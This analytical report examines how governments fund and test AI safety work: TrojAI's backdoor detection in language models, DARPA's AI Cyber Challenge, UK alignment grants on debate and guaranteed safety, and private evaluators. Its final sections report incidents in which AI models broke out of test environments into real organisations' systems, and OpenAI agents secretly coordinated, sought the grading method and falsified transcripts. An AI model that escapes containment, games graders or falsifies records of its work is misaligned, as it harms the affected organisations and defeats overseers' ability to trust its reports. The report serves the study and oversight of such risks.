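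| Kind of model | Round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Text classifiers (positive or negative opinion) | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test set had only 12 models. A detector that is 90 percent accurate would still get all 12 right 28 percent of the time.

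Four detectors had perfect scores in the original round, where every trigger had to succeed more than 95 percent of the time. Carnegie Mellon's testers then tried these detectors on models whose triggers succeeded less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that often fails. In an earlier round with smaller language models, the same kind of change had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so the weakness may be specific to the detectors for large models.

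The language models in the test were also easier to check than those a buyer might face. Training one from scratch was too expensive, so the testers planted trojans by training existing public models a little further, which lets a detector compare the suspect model with the original. The largest model in the programme had 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), while commercial models can have hundreds of billions. Attackers can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger, and there are far too many of these to search through. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues describe today's large models as an unsolved security problem.

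Removing trojans from language models went badly. The programme scored this by "fidelity", which multiplies the reduction in the trigger's success rate by the share of the model's general ability that survives:

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

Here S is how often the trigger works and A is the model's score on a general knowledge test, each measured before (0) and after (1) the repair. For clean models the first term counts as 1. Judging from the leaderboard's averages, 12 of the 21 test models had trojans and nine were clean. A program that returned every model unchanged would therefore have scored 9/21, or about 0.43. The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52 and left the triggers working about two-thirds of the time. Another team's entry scored 0.42, slightly less than returning every model unchanged would have.

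TrojAI was more useful as a source of knowledge than of finished tools. Its researchers found that clean models can have "natural" trojans, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. Attackers could exploit these trojans, which also set off false alarms. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which supports the policy of funding different approaches. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI had produced more than 150 publications and that outside researchers, including some at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, used its data.

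### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016 tested automatic software repair on simplified programs in an artificial computer system, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning entry in the later AI Cyber Challenge. For that later contest, which ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H wanted systems that could protect real open-source software, the freely available code that hospitals and power companies rely on.

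This time the reward was prize money. DARPA (2024) announced $29.5 million in total, and finalists had to agree to release their systems to the public. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Prizes put more of the risk on competitors than research contracts do, since a team can work for months and win nothing.

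The final lasted about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*. Several of them belonged to the winning team and others to Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest, so they are well informed but not impartial. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and nobody could help its system once the final had begun. The organisers planted flaws in real projects, and wrote most of these flaws from scratch so that the language models could not have seen them in training.

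A system earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed, up to six for a repair, and up to one for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct. Correctly linking the findings about one flaw earned up to seven points, and a wrong link could lose as many. Late answers earned less. Teams also lost points on a project if many of their answers were wrong. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct answers. A team that was right half the time lost about 6 percent, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent. Theori lost 16.3 points under this rule and would otherwise have finished second.

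Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws in the scored projects (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier they had found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower figures of 77 and 61 percent because it counts 70 planted flaws. The counts probably differ because the organisers left five projects out of the scoring. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18 of these, with 11 repairs, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 repairs.

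### A repair for $152?

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws and which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "task" could be a proof, a repair, a judgement on a warning or a set of links. Computing and language models for the seven systems cost $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successful tasks at $152 each. That is far more tasks than 63 flaws could provide unless DARPA counted the same flaws many times.

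Dividing the full $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that at least one system repaired gives a cost of about $8,300 per repair. A user might pay less, because they would run one system rather than seven. Neither figure includes the prizes or two years of the engineers' time.

The scores are also a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, while Trail of Bits scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. One large project, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the leading systems. Another team lost most of its points for repairs because of a software bug. A system that applied well-known techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three. The ranking is useful to a buyer who wants a working product, but an agency deciding which technique to fund next would have to look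 beyond it.

Automatic checks can also accept bad repairs. Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were by giving them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and to a simple repair program. Experts then read the repairs that passed automatic checks, and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other program's 57. Some rejected repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges. Even the two top teams had error rates of 16 to 21 percent. A maintainer who trusted the automatic checks would let some of these mistakes into working software, and paying an expert to read every repair would add to the cost.

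The organisers could at least correct the scoring as they went. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw existed before it could get credit for repairing it, which was unfair to systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. In the final, they tested each repair against the proofs from every team. They also held three unscored rounds before the final to find faults in the contest itself.

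### From prize to use

DARPA released four of the seven systems on the day it announced the winners and promised the rest within weeks, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). It then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software and work with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 pieces of software by March 2026. If DARPA paid out the full sum, it spent about $17,000 per flaw, roughly twice the cost of a repair in the final. However, that money also paid for the work with maintainers.

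The systems are difficult for others to use. They ran on large groups of rented computers and cost hundreds of dollars per project, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers who need something that works on a single machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a low-budget category. The OSS-CRS project has begun adapting the finalists' systems for wider use.

AI companies' models have become better at hacking, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only eight months after the final. Zhang and colleagues think that stronger models allow the next generation of systems to be simpler, and that the finalists' methods of combining language models with traditional tools will remain a useful guide. The rules let teams use commercial models, so the systems can benefit from newer ones, and not all of the money DARPA spent is lost.

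TrojAI had more trouble keeping up. IARPA planned it in 2019, when image classifiers were the obvious subject. It couldn't begin work on large language models until Meta released one that researchers could download, in February 2023, and the first round on them came 14 months later. The programme ended without testing reasoning models or AI agents. A programme manager can change the subject of the next round, but the testers then have to build a new set of models, and each set costs more as the models grow. The testers trained more than 47,000 models in all, including about 28,000 that they left out of the official sets.

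### Planted faults and real ones

Both programmes could score the results because the testers had planted the faults themselves and knew the right answers. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, or different in other ways. The AI Cyber Challenge had a partial check on this, because its systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. TrojAI had no such check. Its testers had made every deliberate trojan in the programme, and a detector that finds those may miss one made by a foreign intelligence service.

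A government could commission other AI safety tools this way. It could plant dangerous knowledge in a model and pay teams to remove it, or train a model to hide an ability and pay teams to bring it out. In each case it would need testers who can build convincing examples and have no stake in which team wins. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of it has no answer that a tester could plant, so a government has to fund that work without a scored test.

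## Grants for alignment research whose results are hard to score

Alignment researchers have no answer key like the one TrojAI's testers had. A model that behaves well in every test may have the goals its developers and users intend, or it may have learned only to behave well in tests.

Researchers also need methods that will work on future systems more capable than today's. AISI thinks current methods are probably insufficient for those systems, so a method that gets excellent results now could still fail later. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who advises AISI on its alignment grants, says that the general goals may be simple to state but that making them concrete will take a lot of research.

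Britain has funded this kind of research in two ways. AISI's Alignment Project has divided £27 million among 60 projects in many fields. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into a single idea.

### Sixty projects from 800 applications

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support it. The public partners include ARIA, the national funding body UK Research and Innovation, and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia.

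AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the project's two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for using AI models, and advice from AISI's alignment team. Some partners fund researchers in their own country. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. At that maximum, $1 million would fund all four for about 18 months.

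AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first form allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. AISI judged these outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled the shortlist for one week after the closing date, which is very little time to judge more than 800 proposals, some of them in advanced mathematics.

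AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and gave each applicant a Research Sponsor, an expert who spent four weeks helping to improve the plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The sponsors did not sit on the final panel, which was sensible because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal is likely to want it to win. Sixty projects in eight countries received funding, about one in every 13 applications.

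This way of choosing takes a lot of expert time. If each sponsor handled five proposals, AISI needed about 20 sponsors, equal to a fifth of its technical staff, for a month, though probably not full time. A ministry without its own researchers could hire reviewers to rank proposals, but it would have trouble improving the proposals.

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, relied more on outsiders. It paid for research on protecting infrastructure and society from AI risks, and two parts of UK Research and Innovation ran the assessment. According to UK AISI, more than 150 external reviewers reduced over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel then chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000. AISI introduced the sponsors with the Challenge Fund, which it opened in March 2025 for research on AI misuse and security. AISI's *Grants* lists the fund's awards as £50,000 to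 £200,000 per project.

### Paying for work that may fail

AISI pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but small organisations may struggle to pay salaries before the grant arrives. AISI can pay in advance only in exceptional cases.

Milestones are also less suited to theoretical research. A mathematician can promise to write up an attempted proof by March but can't promise that the proof will work. Meeting a milestone therefore mostly shows that the researcher has made an effort, and an expert must decide whether a failed attempt was instructive.

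AISI has people who can judge research whose results are hard to score. Sponsors may hold check-in meetings with recipients, and they help to decide how often each project should report. At the end, the Alignment Project team reads a final report and assesses whether the researchers have delivered what they agreed. But the team chose the projects, so it has a reason to judge them favourably. Outside reviewers who had no part in choosing them could give a more credible judgement, particularly if they reviewed the work again a few years later.

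### Debate before a weaker judge

Much of AISI's research agenda is about scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check directly. One method is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a person or a weaker model decides who won. The developer trains the models to win, hoping that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

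For example, one model might claim that a large program has no security holes. Its opponent claims that a particular function has one. The two narrow the dispute to a single line, which the judge can read without having to understand the whole program.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, offers a way to analyse this. Suppose the answer to a question is yes exactly when the following statement is true:

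∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … ∀xₙ φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Each *x* is either 0 or 1. The statement means that there is a choice of x₁ such that, whatever x₂ is, there is a choice of x₃, and so on, that makes the final condition φ true. Checking every combination would take 2ⁿ steps, or more than a million billion if *n* is 50.

In a debate, the model that answers yes chooses x₁, x₃ and the other odd-numbered values, while its opponent chooses the even-numbered ones. The judge then checks φ once with those values. The first model can always win by choosing well if the statement is true, and the opponent can if it is false. With perfect play, the judge therefore gets the right answer by checking one sequence of 50 choices.

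This covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A judge who instead hears a single argument from one untrusted model can reliably confirm only answers that have a short proof. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that the problems with such answers form a much smaller class.

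Perfect play is a big assumption, because a dishonest model could split a false argument into thousands of steps so that finding the faulty one is as hard as answering the original question. Its honest opponent might correctly reject the conclusion but be unable to show the judge which step is wrong. Theorists therefore look for rules under which an honest model can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. People are also imperfect judges, and for many questions about what an AI system should do, nobody can write down a condition φ.

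Mathematicians can check a theorem about debate between AI systems, and experimenters can test debate on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Neither the proof nor the experiments can show that debate would work on a system that understands more than the experimenters do.

AISI's agenda reflects the interests of its own staff. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says it has many questions on debate largely because AISI's researchers and their collaborators had already studied the subject, and that the extra detail does not mean debate is more important. AISI also listed other fields, and the priorities in Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* begin with information theory, cryptography, complexity theory and game theory.

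### Three of the funded projects

AISI described three of the 60 projects when it announced the awards. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. As in debate, the system splits the work between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. Another part tracks the source and trustworthiness of information from the web. A weakness is that two components trained together could converge on a readable explanation that isn't the real reason for their conclusion.

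Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's expert board. The board's advertised role is to set the direction of the whole fund, so he may have had no part in judging LawZero's proposal. Advisers with no connection to any applicant are hard to find in a small field, which is a good reason for AISI to publish who withdrew from which decisions.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour. They are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what its designers can gain by controlling what it remembers. A developer can delete an AI agent's memory, which an employer can't do with a worker. A model with no memory of earlier safety tests might, for instance, be less able to recognise the next one.

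At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training. Many settings of these numbers can perform equally well in training, and developers can't easily predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If this holds for large models, developers might be able to make training more likely to end with an aligned model than with a simpler, misaligned one.

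The Stanford project is the easiest of the three to score, at least in part. The researchers can measure how fast training runs and whether the results follow the predicted distribution. They would still need a way to tell an aligned model from one that only appears aligned.

AISI's announcement describes the aims of these projects but not their results. By December 2026 the projects had been running for about a year at most, which is too short to judge most theoretical research.

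### ARIA's mathematical guarantees

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, aimed to limit what an AI system could do, leaving aside the question of the system's goals. ARIA planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI systems and provide the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect from nuclear power stations and passenger aircraft.

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The first is a mathematical model of the world in which the AI system acts, such as an electricity grid. The second is a specification of what is acceptable. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis by Nora Ammann, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The third is a certificate, which is evidence that the system meets the specification, in a form that a simple program can check.

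One kind of certificate works roughly as follows. Let xₜ be the state of the grid at step *t*, with blackouts among the unsafe states. The certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next:

E[V(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ] ≤ V(xₜ)

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V(x₀), the value at the start. If V(x₀) is 0.001, the risk is at most one in 1,000, because a quantity that doesn't rise on average can't climb from 0.001 to 1 more often than that. Finding a suitable V may take a lot of computing, but checking one takes much less. An untrusted AI system can therefore do the search, as long as people trust the checker.

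The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid. If the model leaves out hackers, the one-in-1,000 limit doesn't cover attacks. Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems take over the proofs, people will have to examine the specifications and assumptions with particular care. ARIA can score a proof automatically, but it still needs engineers to judge whether the proof applies to the real grid.

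### The change of direction

ARIA originally divided the programme into three areas: mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 ARIA announced nine teams for the applications. ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning area, to train specialised AI systems to use the mathematical tools.

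ARIA cancelled that funding call in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, recalls telling colleagues that they would probably select no teams. Leading models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

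The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. Ammann, who has since taken over from Dalrymple, gives a second reason for changing the programme. ARIA had hoped for an international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and this had become less likely.

The programme now concentrates on proving that software and hardware are secure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. ARIA has also dropped a planned second phase of applications such as energy grids, though the first-phase projects can finish. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, its cybersecurity call offers up to £3.5 million to teams building products that a red team will attack with AI tools. This testing resembles DARPA's method of scoring results, and ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to run DARPA programmes.

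ARIA has spent the money slowly. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* lists spending on Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that then contained the programme, as £2.3 million in 2024–25 and £14.6 million in 2025–26, which together is less than a third of the £59 million. Spending the rest by the programme's planned end in December 2027 would take about £2 million a month, compared with £1.2 million a month in 2025–26. ARIA is not obliged to do so, because it adjusts funding as results come in and may stop projects that disappoint.

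In the accounts, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, writes that the agency has revised its AI programmes "while staying true to their original intent". The programme has kept the mathematics, and secure software would also be valuable as AI systems get better at hacking and could help to contain them. But the programme no longer aims for an agreed gatekeeper for powerful AI, and its new results will be easier to score partly because the question is easier.

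### Would companies have done the research anyway?

Public grants add little if they pay for work that AI companies would have done themselves. AISI asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that would not otherwise take place, but they have an incentive to claim that theirs qualifies.

ARIA's cancelled call was for work that companies were likely to do anyway. Better reasoning helps them sell their models, so ARIA could expect to get it without paying. The same could eventually be true of much alignment research if companies' models learn to do it. ARIA noticed in time to cancel, but a ministry with no technical staff might have spent the £18 million.

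Theoretical work on debate or memory design is a better use of grants because it may take years to be useful, a company can't easily keep the benefits to itself, and it may show that a popular method doesn't work. AISI also tried not to duplicate what others were funding. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* concentrates on areas that AISI thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates".

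The project has also brought in new people. Bergemann and Morris are established economists who could easily have kept working on other subjects, so their grant probably created new alignment research. LawZero was already working on safe AI, so its grant is more likely to speed up existing plans. Newcomers may leave if the money stops. AISI promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August it thought a similar programme was unlikely that year. It still expected to run other academic grants.

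The fund is large compared with charitable funding for alignment. Its initial £15 million was worth about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the year before the launch. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

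Grant funding is small beside the companies' resources. AISI's recruits have turned down pay packages worth millions, so an average grant of £450,000 would not pay for one such researcher at a company. Grant recipients also lack the access that companies have to their own models. Credits let them query a commercial model, which is black-box access, and cloud computing lets them train or examine open-weight models. The support AISI advertises doesn't include access to unreleased models or companies' methods for training them. These limits matter little for proving a theorem about debate, but they matter a great deal for testing a new optimiser, which may behave differently at the scale of the largest models.

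Grants are slow too. The Alignment Project announced its awards almost seven months after it launched, and ARIA's machine-learning plan was out of date within two years. Theorems are less likely to go out of date so quickly, which is another reason to spend public money on theory.

Public funding also has the advantage of independence, since academics can publish results that embarrass a developer. The Alignment Project weakens this advantage by taking money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and by letting each funder score applications on its own criteria. A company could mark down a project that threatened its interests. AISI could prevent this by accepting the companies' money but having others score the applications.

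It is also unclear how much of the companies' money would have gone to safety research anyway. OpenAI's Mia Glaese supports the fund because difficult problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. If OpenAI would otherwise have spent its £5.6 million on products, the fund has added that much research, but if the money would have gone to other outside safety research, the fund has only changed who chooses the projects.

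In two or three years, AISI could get better evidence by checking how many of the 41 rejected finalists did the research anyway. If most did, the grants to the 60 winners probably added little.

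## Private evaluators and the misconfigured tests of 2026

A private evaluator can usually begin work much sooner than a grant recipient, because it already has tests, staff and contacts at the AI companies. But it needs a company's permission to see an unreleased model, and some evaluators depend on the companies for income. In 2026, models from several companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests in an environment built by Irregular, a private evaluator. Another evaluator, METR, investigated a similar attack by models that OpenAI was testing itself.

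### Who pays the evaluators

METR, a non-profit, takes no fees from the companies whose models it tests. Donors pay for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but the companies let it use their models for free. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* adds that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. On one project, some people involved had close personal relationships with company employees.

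Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers include the leading AI companies. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it from the inside. The two companies already had a joint business group, and a number of evaluators have argued in an open letter that anyone in this role should have no other significant business with the company being evaluated, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fee, but it has more to lose if a harsh report damages the joint business.

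In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Few evaluators could be fully independent operationally, since nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help. A government could pay the evaluators, as the American testing centre and the European Commission have done with SecureBio. This would remove the influence of the company's fee, but the company would still control access to the model unless the law took that control away, as EU law does.

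### Time, access and the right to publish

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology before the model's release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four days, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, says outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Unless a government could make the developer wait, hiring SecureBio for such a test would get it four days of work, whatever the contract said.

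Developers usually set such terms in separate contracts that the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some terms became public in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* give Anthropic's terms. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

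| Evaluator | Host | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, with laptops, offices and internal tools much like those of the company's own risk assessors | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews | SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission |
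| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the company has not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports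 that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the evaluator's team. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell the public so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this kind of right essential to the agreement. It lets readers judge how much the company's restrictions have weakened a report. A regulator would probably want to know first whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, but thezvi points out that none of the company's four evaluators will check this (the fourth is Goodfire, which studies the internal workings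 of models).

A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the company never uses it on the reports they see. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October 2026 review of part of its risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their own conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't know about a review that a company has blocked.

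METR had better terms for a second review, which drew on about 11 weeks of internal data from Anthropic. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it found that the public version of the risk report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms let METR publish these disagreements, although the redactions kept it from giving its more detailed estimates.

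A ministry that commissions an evaluation needs those details as well as the published summary. An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer may not be allowed to share them, so the ministry has to agree on access with both parties before the work begins.

### The tests that reached real organisations

The evaluator Irregular tests whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. It builds a simulated company network and gives the model a target inside it. It typically runs thousands of simulations before a release, with results due in 48 to 72 hours. The AI companies switch off some of their safeguards for these tests, which makes it much more important to keep the model contained within the simulation.

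On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own past test runs for anything similar. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations in six runs. Four of these runs affected the same organisation, and in them the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. All six runs used or interacted with an environment that Irregular had built.

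The main fault was that Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, while Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. In one scenario, Irregular had also invented a company whose name matched a real web domain. Irregular's staff normally check for such matches but missed this obscure one.

Other customers had the same problem. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test because of a matching name. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) confirms that it also involved Irregular. In September, Google confirmed its own case from a May test.

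Outsiders still don't know the full number, and The Record reports that Irregular did not give a total. Irregular traces the problem to a "single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic describes three scenarios in its own cases alone. The two companies may be counting differently, since Irregular focuses on the scenario with the matching name. A ministry that had hired Irregular would want the total, and its contract should entitle it to that figure.

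### Who should have contained the models

Irregular built the test environment, so it was in the best position to know that the machines were online. Anthropic supplied models without their usual safeguards and wrote the instructions that were wrong about internet access. It attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says either could have checked the connections beforehand or read the logs more carefully. Anthropic has decided to make its fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with its customers. These accounts suggest that each company had relied on the other to ensure the simulation was isolated from the internet.

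In Hart and colleagues' terms, checking the network before every run is effort that the customer can't easily observe, and a contractor with 48 hours to deliver has a reason to skip it. There is no evidence that Irregular skipped the check to save money. The deadlines come from companies that want to release their models, and a government with the same deadline would put the same pressure on its contractor.

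The tests were also hard to monitor. Software that detects cyberattacks raises constant alarms when the model is supposed to attack something. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. Random checks would therefore have been a poor safeguard, while testing the internet connection before the first run would have taken very little time.

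### Months to notice, a day to find

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and contacted the organisations on 27 July.

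The AI agents used in the July search overlooked a group of transcripts from tests with internet access, so the search missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR for an independent review.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million to examine more closely. All four incidents came from tests by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A small evaluator or a ministry could not easily afford a search that large. Neither can begin one if only the developer and the contractor hold the records, so a government needs its own copy or a right to demand one.

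### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR studied the attack on Hugging Face in more depth than any other outsider. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports its findings. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

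OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that its AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

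Wijk and colleagues also found that the test had contributed to the behaviour. The developers of ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks OpenAI was using, estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Many believed that a grader would read their transcripts, so they also studied how to falsify them. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. This is awkward for evaluators, because transcripts are usually their main evidence of what a model has done.

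OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the team back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had put the data together, and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. The team's work gave the public a second account of the incident and also benefited OpenAI's own report, which drew on it.

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their investigation was not a check of it. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how OpenAI had handled the incident and what it planned to change. A government investigator would want to examine both, but would need legal powers or much broader permission from the company.

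Time also limited the investigation. To read all the transcripts during their six days on site, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 very long documents a day. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

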